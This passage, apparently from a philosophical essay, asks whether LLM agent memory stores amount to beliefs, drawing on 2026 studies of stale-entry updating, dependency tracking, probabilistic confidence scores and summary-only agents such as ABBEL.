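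A capable model can also edit the store well if it receives the right entries. In *StaleBench* (2026), the model GLM-4.6 decided which old entries to rewrite or delete as new ones arrived, and the agent answered 98% of questions correctly. When the new messages used short forms of names, accuracy fell to 81%. The search no longer found the entries under the full names, so the model could not correct them. A person might similarly fail to connect "the old place" with an entry about Mill Lane, although someone who worked there probably wouldn't.

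### Recording why an entry was true

In 1979 Jon Doyle described a truth maintenance system, a program that recorded the reasons for each of its beliefs. If a reason failed, the program withdrew the beliefs that depended on it, unless they had other support. This was manageable because a person or the program's own reasoning had stated each reason explicitly, whereas an agent's notes file mostly leaves the reasons out.

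Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *PACMI*, applied Doyle's idea to notes in English. Suppose a user moves from Sydney to San Francisco. Once a model recognises that the new message replaces the Sydney entry, code follows the links from that entry to others. It marks claims that the Sydney entry supported as needing verification, and decisions based on those claims as only of historical interest. It deletes nothing, so the agent can still say where the user used to live. Keeping old entries matters for belief as well as for record-keeping, since people who learn that a museum is gone usually still remember where it was. When a model rewrote old entries in place instead, the agent answered only 42% of questions about the past correctly.

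PACMI answered 99% of 300 test questions correctly, and the best other method answered 90%. However, human annotators had supplied the links between entries, which is the hardest part of the task. Each store also had only six old entries, so the model could usually see the new evidence and most of the old entries anyway. Turning off the step that follows the links raised the number of wrong answers from 3 to 11, a difference just short of statistical significance. Removing the check for stale premises in questions had a much larger effect, lowering accuracy to 83%.

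In StateGraph, a later system with the same lead author, a model tries to identify the links between entries itself (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026, *A State Change Is Local, Its Consequences Are Not*). It considers pairs of entries that might be connected and judges whether the second would still hold if the first stopped being true and everything else stayed the same.

In one scenario, an order is addressed to 12 Elm Street. A courier label uses that address, a Thursday delivery estimate depends on the label's route, and an unsent email tells Lena about Thursday. There is also a handwritten gift note. When the user changed the address to 88 Oak Avenue, StateGraph marked the label, the estimate and the email as out of date, but not the gift note.

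The example includes the gift note because integration requires appropriate changes, and withdrawing too much is also a mistake. If the courier had separately confirmed Thursday for the new address, the estimate should have stood. StateGraph checks for such independent support before withdrawing anything. It withdrew 5.2% of the entries it should have kept, and 21% when the researchers removed that check.

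Long chains of dependence are harder to update correctly than short ones. On a scale where 100 means marking every affected entry and no others, a version of CUPMEM scored 75.8 when the affected entry was one step from the change and 49.1 when the chain had three or more steps. StateGraph's score fell from 82.7 to 75.1. The researchers wrote the 50 scenarios themselves, and only ten had the longer chains, so these figures are early evidence. StateGraph also missed more than a third of the links that annotators had marked.

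### True notes that lead to wrong actions

*Memories That Outlive Their Reasons* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) gives the clearest demonstration of Weiskopf's point in a recent model, OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna with its reasoning mode switched off. The simulated agent publishes things such as software libraries only if they pass a security check, and a library passes only if everything it relies on passes too. In one case, a library used a model signed with a particular key. The agent checked the library, the model and the key, and recorded that all three had passed. Many conversations later, the user mentioned that the key was no longer valid, and later still asked the agent to publish the library.

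When the agent was told to reuse facts already established in its memory, it published 62% of the items that depended, further up the chain, on something that was no longer true. Every record it relied on had been true when written. If the record about the library was a belief, the agent kept believing it long after learning something that made it false.

Better reasoning would have helped in only some of these cases. The agent decided on 657 such items from memory alone when the retrieved text did not mention the failure, and it published 645 of them. Even a perfect reasoner could not have detected the failure without running the check again, because the retrieved text would have been the same if the key had still been valid. In another 318 cases the retrieved text did mention the failure, and the agent still published 199. More capable models may handle cases where the retrieved text mentions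 the failure, but errors in the other cases will persist unless the store or the search changes.

The researchers' remedy, Tether, relies on the agent usually having its reasons in front of it when it reaches a conclusion. At that point, a model records what each verdict depends on. Whenever the agent later retrieves a verdict, code follows those links through the whole store. If anything the verdict depends on has failed, the agent sees the verdict as unsettled and can check again. Tether cut the share of failing items that the agent published to 0.3%. When users explained the dependencies in a separate conversation from the check, the share rose to between 9% and 22%, because the model often failed to attach the links.

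Tether changes what the agent sees of the stored verdict but never the verdict itself. Somebody who opened the store would read that the library had passed, while the agent treated the matter as open. The entry would have become better integrated but less reliable as a guide to what the agent believes. CUPMEM and PACMI avoid this by writing the status next to the entry.

### Correcting the answer instead of the store

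Other methods leave the stored entries unchanged and correct how the agent uses them. *Can Agent Memory Systems Track Evolving State?* (2026) describes a prompt that tells the model to reconstruct every relevant change in order before it answers, and to note any values derived from facts that have since changed.

In *When Memory Updates but Behavior Does Not*, Sun and He (2026) had software check the agent's draft answer. Suppose a user has moved from Seattle to Austin and asks for ideas for the weekend. A draft that recommends places in Seattle relies on the old address without stating it, so a checker that looks only for false statements can easily miss the mistake. One such checker, running on GPT-5.5, found the stale assumption in 88% of answers to direct questions but only 38% of answers to open requests. Sun and He's system, StateAuditor, therefore also starts from each changed fact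 and looks for signs that the draft still depends on the old value.

On Chao and colleagues' full set of scenarios, Claude Sonnet 5 scored 39.5% when a search supplied it with short extracts from the history. An earlier version of StateAuditor raised this to 68.6%, and the final version to 73.6%. (A version that could see all three questions about a scenario together scored 87.9%, but an agent in ordinary use couldn't do this.) For open requests after a dependent change, accuracy rose from 49% to 75.5%. The starting score was low partly because the search found both the old and the new message in only 58% of cases.

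The final version rewrote 80% of the answers even in tests where nothing relevant had changed, mostly to add a question asking the user to confirm something. A more restrained version rewrote 3% and scored 72.3%.

An agent with StateAuditor could keep "lives in Seattle" in its store for years and never act on it. Judged by its behaviour, it would believe the user lives in Austin. If the only new entry was about setting up utilities for an Austin apartment, that belief would be implicit. The Seattle entry would be an old record that the software had to keep working around.

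### No belief, or a badly kept one?

People also fail to update. A man who knows that two friends have divorced may still address a Christmas card to both of them because he didn't think of the divorce while writing the envelope. Weiskopf accepts that people are far from perfectly consistent. Chao and colleagues compared only models and memory systems, so we can't infer from their scores how well a person would do after reading a novel-length record of someone else's conversation.

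*Probing Stability-Plasticity Tradeoffs in Agent Memory through Cognitive Experimental Paradigms* (2026) took its tests from research on human memory. The strongest systems had the most trouble when similar facts competed with one another, and scored only 89% when given the correct evidence. Systems that merged or rewrote entries often lost the record of where information came from, which made them more vulnerable to misinformation.

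The man with the Christmas card differs from a plain notes file in how often his updating works. He has probably made dozens of other adjustments since the divorce without noticing, such as no longer expecting to find both friends at the same house. LightMem left almost every undermined entry unchanged, even when given the entry, so its failures are hard to describe as occasional lapses.

Weiskopf's condition covers only information that the believer takes to be relevant, which partly excuses LightMem. GPT-4o-mini, the model behind LightMem, often failed to identify that a dependent fact had changed, even when asked directly. Someone who doesn't see what a broken leg has to do with cycling is a poor reasoner, but she can still have beliefs about cycling. The excuse is weaker for more capable models, which can often identify the connection when asked.

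Weiskopf may also be asking for more than people manage. He assumes that Waldo's belief about the latte would change when Waldo heard about the demolition. Everyday experience shows only that Waldo wouldn't set off for the café. Perhaps the belief stays the same until he next wants a coffee, remembers the demolition and reconsiders. If human memory often works like that, a store doesn't need to correct every dependent entry at once, as long as the agent retrieves the relevant change whenever it is about to rely on an old entry. Tether does roughly this, but an ordinary similarity search often doesn't.

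So the experiments count against treating every entry in an ordinary store as a belief, but they don't rule out that some entries are beliefs. If nothing reliably connects the parking note to the news of the move, the note is more like a page in Otto's notebook than a belief. But if the software usually makes that connection and misses it this time, we can reasonably call the note a belief that the agent has failed to update. The problem hardly arises for entries like the user's date of birth, which will still be correct after she changes offices, breaks a leg or moves to Austin. An agent could believe that entry even with a store that never revises anything.

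## Does storing confidence, or a single written state, bring a store closer to belief?

A user recorded as living in Seattle mentions setting up utilities for an apartment in Portland. She has probably moved, but she might be helping her daughter move. A store that keeps one city per user can only keep Seattle or replace it, whereas a person who heard the remark could become less sure that she lives in Seattle. Philosophers call a person's confidence in a claim their degree of belief, and usually express it as a number from 0 to 1.

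Some researchers have built stores that record confidence as numbers. Others have agents write a single summary of what they know, rewrite it after every step, and choose actions with no other record of what they have observed. Both groups call the stored content "beliefs".

### Updating by Bayes's rule

Bayes's rule gives each possibility a new probability in proportion to its old probability multiplied by how likely the evidence would be if that possibility were true. Suppose the agent gives Seattle 0.9 and Portland 0.1, and the remark about utilities is 20 times likelier if the user lives in Portland:

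$$P(\text{Portland} \mid \text{remark}) = \frac{0.1 \times 20}{0.1 \times 20 + 0.9 \times 1} = \frac{2}{2.9} \approx 0.69$$

The probability that she lives in Seattle falls to 0.31. A second, independent remark of the same strength would raise the probability of Portland to 0.98. Software that overwrites would have switched to Portland after the first remark. It would also have switched after a remark that was only twice as likely if she lived in Portland as if she lived in Seattle, which under Bayes's rule would raise the probability of Portland to 0.18.

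Singh (2026), in *When Does Belief-Based Agent Memory Help?*, built a memory called Nous that stores the possible values of each attribute of a person or thing, with probabilities that add up to 1. The basic version assigns every statement the same reliability. If that reliability is 0.99, a single statement that the user lives in Portland raises the probability of Portland from 0.1 to 0.92, so in practice the basic version behaves much like a memory that overwrites the old value with the new one.

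In Singh's first test, overwriting did as well as Bayesian updating. The test used 385 questions from LoCoMo, a widely used set of long conversations. A model acting as judge gave the answers an average score of 69.6 with Bayesian updating and 72.5 with overwriting. A stricter measure, which counts the words an answer shares with the correct one, gave 36.8 and 36.3, respectively. Singh's explanation is that people in these conversations rarely contradict what they said earlier, and when they do, the latest statement is usually right.

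Singh then wrote 60 scenarios full of contradictions and had a model estimate each statement's reliability from its wording. "Confirmed" raised the estimate and "maybe" lowered it. In most scenarios the confident statements were the true ones, but in one group Singh reversed this. These are the percentages of correct answers:

| How the system chose the current value | Confident statements true | Confident statements false |
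|---|---|---|
| Bayesian updating with reliability | 100 | 0 |
| Latest statement | 67 | 42 |
| Most frequent statement | 46 | 50 |
| A model reading every statement | 90 | 17 |

Singh arranged for the reliability estimates to be good, and the perfect score shows that the arithmetic works under that condition. The test didn't measure how often confident people are right in real conversations.

The rule can also treat a hesitant statement as evidence against what it says. Singh takes a statement's reliability as the probability of hearing that value if it is true, and divides the remainder among the alternatives. Hedged statements had an average reliability of 0.23. If Seattle and Portland are the only candidates, hearing "I think she's in Portland now" would therefore lower the probability of Portland from 0.1 to about 0.03. A sensible listener might give the remark little weight, but wouldn't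 take it as evidence for Seattle.

Wording is also easy to fake, and false statements that Singh phrased confidently received a reliability of 0.96. A later version therefore caps a statement's reliability according to its source. With a cap of 0.2, 50 false statements from a distrusted source couldn't overturn what four trusted statements had established. But when a true correction came from a source capped at 0.3, average accuracy fell from 100% to 54%. One would expect both results from a rule that treats a distrusted source as usually wrong rather than uninformative.

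### Keeping rival conclusions

*Belief Memory* (Liao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) addresses conclusions that an agent never questions. If an online service times out a few times, an agent may write "the service has failed" and stop using it, so it never discovers that the service was only busy. The paper's system, BeliefMem, stores both explanations as separate entries, each with its own score.

BeliefMem doesn't use Bayes's rule. When new evidence of strength Δ supports a conclusion with score p, the software applies a formula known as noisy-OR:

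$$p' = 1 - (1 - p)(1 - \Delta)$$

The software treats a conclusion as unsupported only if every piece of evidence for it fails. It combines a score of 0.7 with new evidence of strength 0.5 to give 0.85, and it caps scores at 0.99. If evidence supports a rival conclusion, the original conclusion's score drops to 0.25, regardless of that evidence's strength.

New conclusions start with scores between 0.7 and 0.9. After the remark about utilities, the store could hold Portland at 0.9 and Seattle at 0.25, which add up to more than 1 even though the user presumably lives in only one city. Liao and colleagues say the scores are for ranking and updating, not calibrated probabilities, so conclusions scored at 0.9 needn't be true 90% of the time.

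They tested what the scores contribute by hiding them from the agent, and what the alternatives contribute by keeping only the likeliest conclusion:

| What the agent received | Household tasks completed (%) | LoCoMo word-overlap score |
|---|---|---|
| Rival conclusions with scores | 59.9 | 42.4 |
| Rival conclusions without scores | 51.8 | 28.5 |
| Only the likeliest conclusion | 28.7 | 22.6 |

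Most of the benefit came from keeping the alternatives in the household tasks and from the scores in the conversations. The second result seems to conflict with Singh's finding that probabilities made no difference in conversations. One possible explanation is that a score of 0.25 marks a conclusion as contradicted. An agent that can't see the scores has to guess which of two cities is current, whereas an agent whose software overwrites old values doesn't. Singh's overwriting version also kept a list of every value it had recorded, and removing that list did more harm than removing the Bayesian updating. Both studies fit the view that an agent needs its old conclusions and some sign of which one is current, and a date might show this as well as a probability does.

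### Degree of belief or label?

An agent's degree of belief should affect the risks it takes. Suppose a store holds "The user lives in Portland" with a confidence of 0.69. A sensible agent might post a birthday card to Portland but check with the user before sending a laptop. At 0.98, it might send both without asking. If the agent behaves the same way at both values whatever is at stake, the number isn't working as a degree of belief, even if it is accurate.

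Kumar, Kumar and colleagues (2026) came closer to this test in *Towards a Belief-Based World Model for LLM Agents*. Their agents searched a simulated home for objects and could ask a separate program where an object might be. The program ruled out places as the agent searched them. In one experiment, the researchers made objects much more likely to start in some places than in others. Some agents received the remaining places with their probabilities, listed from most to least likely, while others received the same places in random order without probabilities. Both groups completed a similar share of tasks by the end, but the agents given probabilities finished sooner.

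The information clearly affected the search, but an agent could get the same benefit by going down the list from the top and ignoring the numbers. A stricter test would keep the order and change the numbers, to see whether the agent becomes more willing to check a second place before giving up on the first, or to ask for help.

An agent can also have accurate information and not act on it. In *The Belief-Action Gap in Language Model Agents*, Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied gpt-oss-20b, a fairly small model, in a text maze with a key and a locked door. In three examples, the model correctly reported that a direction was blocked and then moved that way anyway. The reports came from separate calls to the model, so it may not have used that information when it chose its move.

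Okcu and colleagues also estimated how much value each move lost compared with the best move. They based this on what a probe of the model's internal activity indicated about its position and what its past choices suggested it valued. The average loss was 0.467 when the model had to choose immediately and 0.268 when it reasoned first. Yet after reasoning, the same kind of probe located the model less precisely. The model thus used information better without a more precise estimate of its position, which is a reason not to judge a stored number by its accuracy alone.

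*Memory as Belief* (Xu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes BEAM, a memory system that estimates how likely each entry is to help with the current task and uses these estimates to choose what to retrieve. Each estimate is a Beta distribution, whose two parameters act like counts of successes and failures. An entry that has helped in its only attempt and one that has helped in 97 of 100 both have good records, but the second has a much narrower distribution. BEAM draws a random value from each entry's distribution and retrieves the entries with the highest values, so it sometimes retrieves an entry that has rarely been tested. To find out which entries helped, it repeats the task with one of them left out.

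On five sets of difficult questions and programming tasks, BEAM averaged 53.4% with DeepSeek-V4-Flash, compared with 49.5% for the best rival memory. With Gemini 2.5 Flash, the averages were 54.6% and 52.1%. When the researchers selected entries by similarity alone, accuracy fell on all three sets they checked.

But a note can be useful without being true. A note that a train leaves at 9:00 may help someone catch it even if it actually leaves at 9:10. BEAM's "belief" is therefore about how useful the note is, not how likely it is to be true. This belief also isn't quite stored, because a trained model computes the distribution afresh from the task and the entry. What BEAM has learned about usefulness is mostly in that model's weights, where nobody can read it.

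### Acting only on a written summary

Lidayan, Bjorner and colleagues (2025), in *ABBEL*, express uncertainty in words instead. Their agent writes a summary of what it has found out, and this replaces the record of everything it has seen and done. At each step, the software calls the model twice:

$$M(S, A, O) \to S', \qquad M(S') \to A'$$

Here M is the model. In the first call, it reads the task's instructions, its old summary S, its last action A and the resulting observation O, and writes a new summary S′. In the second, it chooses its next action A′ using only the instructions and S′.

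One of the tasks was Wordle, in which a player has six attempts to guess a five-letter word. In one game the word was GUARD, and the agent's summary listed four excluded letters and recorded that the word contained R. The agent then guessed STARE. After the feedback, its new summary put A in position 3 and R in position 4 and added S, T and E to the excluded letters, but did not record the guess itself.

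The other five tasks were Mastermind with a four-digit code, Twenty Questions, guessing a city, solving a murder and diagnosing a customer's technical problem. Lidayan and colleagues ran 40 games of each with three models that are now old. Gemini 2.5 Pro did at least as well with summaries as with the full history in most tasks, but slightly worse in Mastermind. It did much better with summaries in the murder mystery, because with the full history it tended to keep collecting clues until it ran out of turns. DeepSeek R1 and DeepSeek V3 generally did worse with summaries, except in Twenty Questions. They had particular trouble with the murder and the technical problem, where it is harder to tell which details will matter.

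Some failures happened because the summary left something out. When a customer replied "I'm not sure", the agent sometimes didn't update its summary and then asked the same question again, whereas a person would normally remember having asked it.

Other failures came from mistakes that carried forward. In one game of Mastermind, the code was 4518 and the agent's summary still allowed it. The agent guessed 4517 and learned that three digits were correct. While updating the summary, DeepSeek R1 recalled feedback on a guess it had never made. It concluded that the last digit was 7, and its new summary listed only 4527 and 4537 as possible codes, which excluded the true one. The agent no longer had the history that would have exposed the mistake. Later feedback could still contradict the summary, but the agent might run out of turns first.

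This is a practical weakness, but it doesn't count against calling the summary a belief. People also keep conclusions after forgetting the evidence, as Barnett's detective does, and a false belief misleads them in much the same way.

Lidayan and colleagues also trained a small model to write more accurate summaries. In a three-character version of Wordle, software can work out which characters remain possible in each position, so the researchers rewarded the model when its summary matched the software's result. After training, it did better than a model trained with the full history. Many philosophers hold that belief aims at truth, and this reward gives the summary something like that aim, at least in a game where software can check the summary.

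### What the text controls and what the weights supply

Lidayan and colleagues also tried a version in which the model wrote a summary but could still see the full history. DeepSeek R1 often ignored the summary and worked everything out again from the history. The summary was readable in both versions, but the agent needed it only when it couldn't see the full history.

ABBEL therefore meets Smith's causal clause, which requires the readable part to play an essential role in behaviour, better than optional retrieval does. An agent with a notes file may never open it, or may find the same fact elsewhere in its context. Under ABBEL, whatever the agent has learned during the task can affect its next action only through the summary. This is guaranteed only for the summary as a whole, and the model might still ignore a particular line. To test the line about R, someone would have to edit it to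 put the letter in another position and see whether the next guess changed.

Okcu and colleagues' maze experiments give some reason to expect that it would. When they gave the model reasoning text from a different decision, its choice tended to follow that text. The changes they made to the model's internal activity during reasoning had much less effect.

Much of what the agent needs is still unwritten. The Wordle summary doesn't record that GUARD is a word, and the model has to supply its vocabulary and most of its strategy from its weights. The model can also supply mistakes, as in some games where it wrongly assumed that the secret code couldn't repeat a digit and so ruled out codes that were still possible. A reader of the resulting summary would see which codes remained but might not see why the others had been ruled out.

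Words can also convey some of what a probability does. After 15 questions in one game of Twenty Questions, Gemini 2.5 Pro no longer had a leading candidate. It wrote in its summary that its confidence in any specific name was "now low" and that it should ask about embroidery next. This connects the agent's doubt to its next question, which a number such as 0.3 would not do alone.

ABBEL's summaries are better candidates for occurrent belief than for standing belief, because the whole summary is in the model's context whenever it acts. An assistant could keep one between March and June, but it would have to fit everything it knew about the office worker into a text short enough to reread and rewrite at every step. The news of a move would then appear in the same call as the old address and the parking note, which is roughly what Waldo would achieve by going through every page of his notebook.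 The facts that the agents had to discover in the six tasks stayed fixed, so we can't tell from the results whether a model would then revise the parking note, as Chao and colleagues' scenarios require. Once the summary grew too long, the developer would have to move some of it into a separate store, and the agent would again depend on retrieval for that part.
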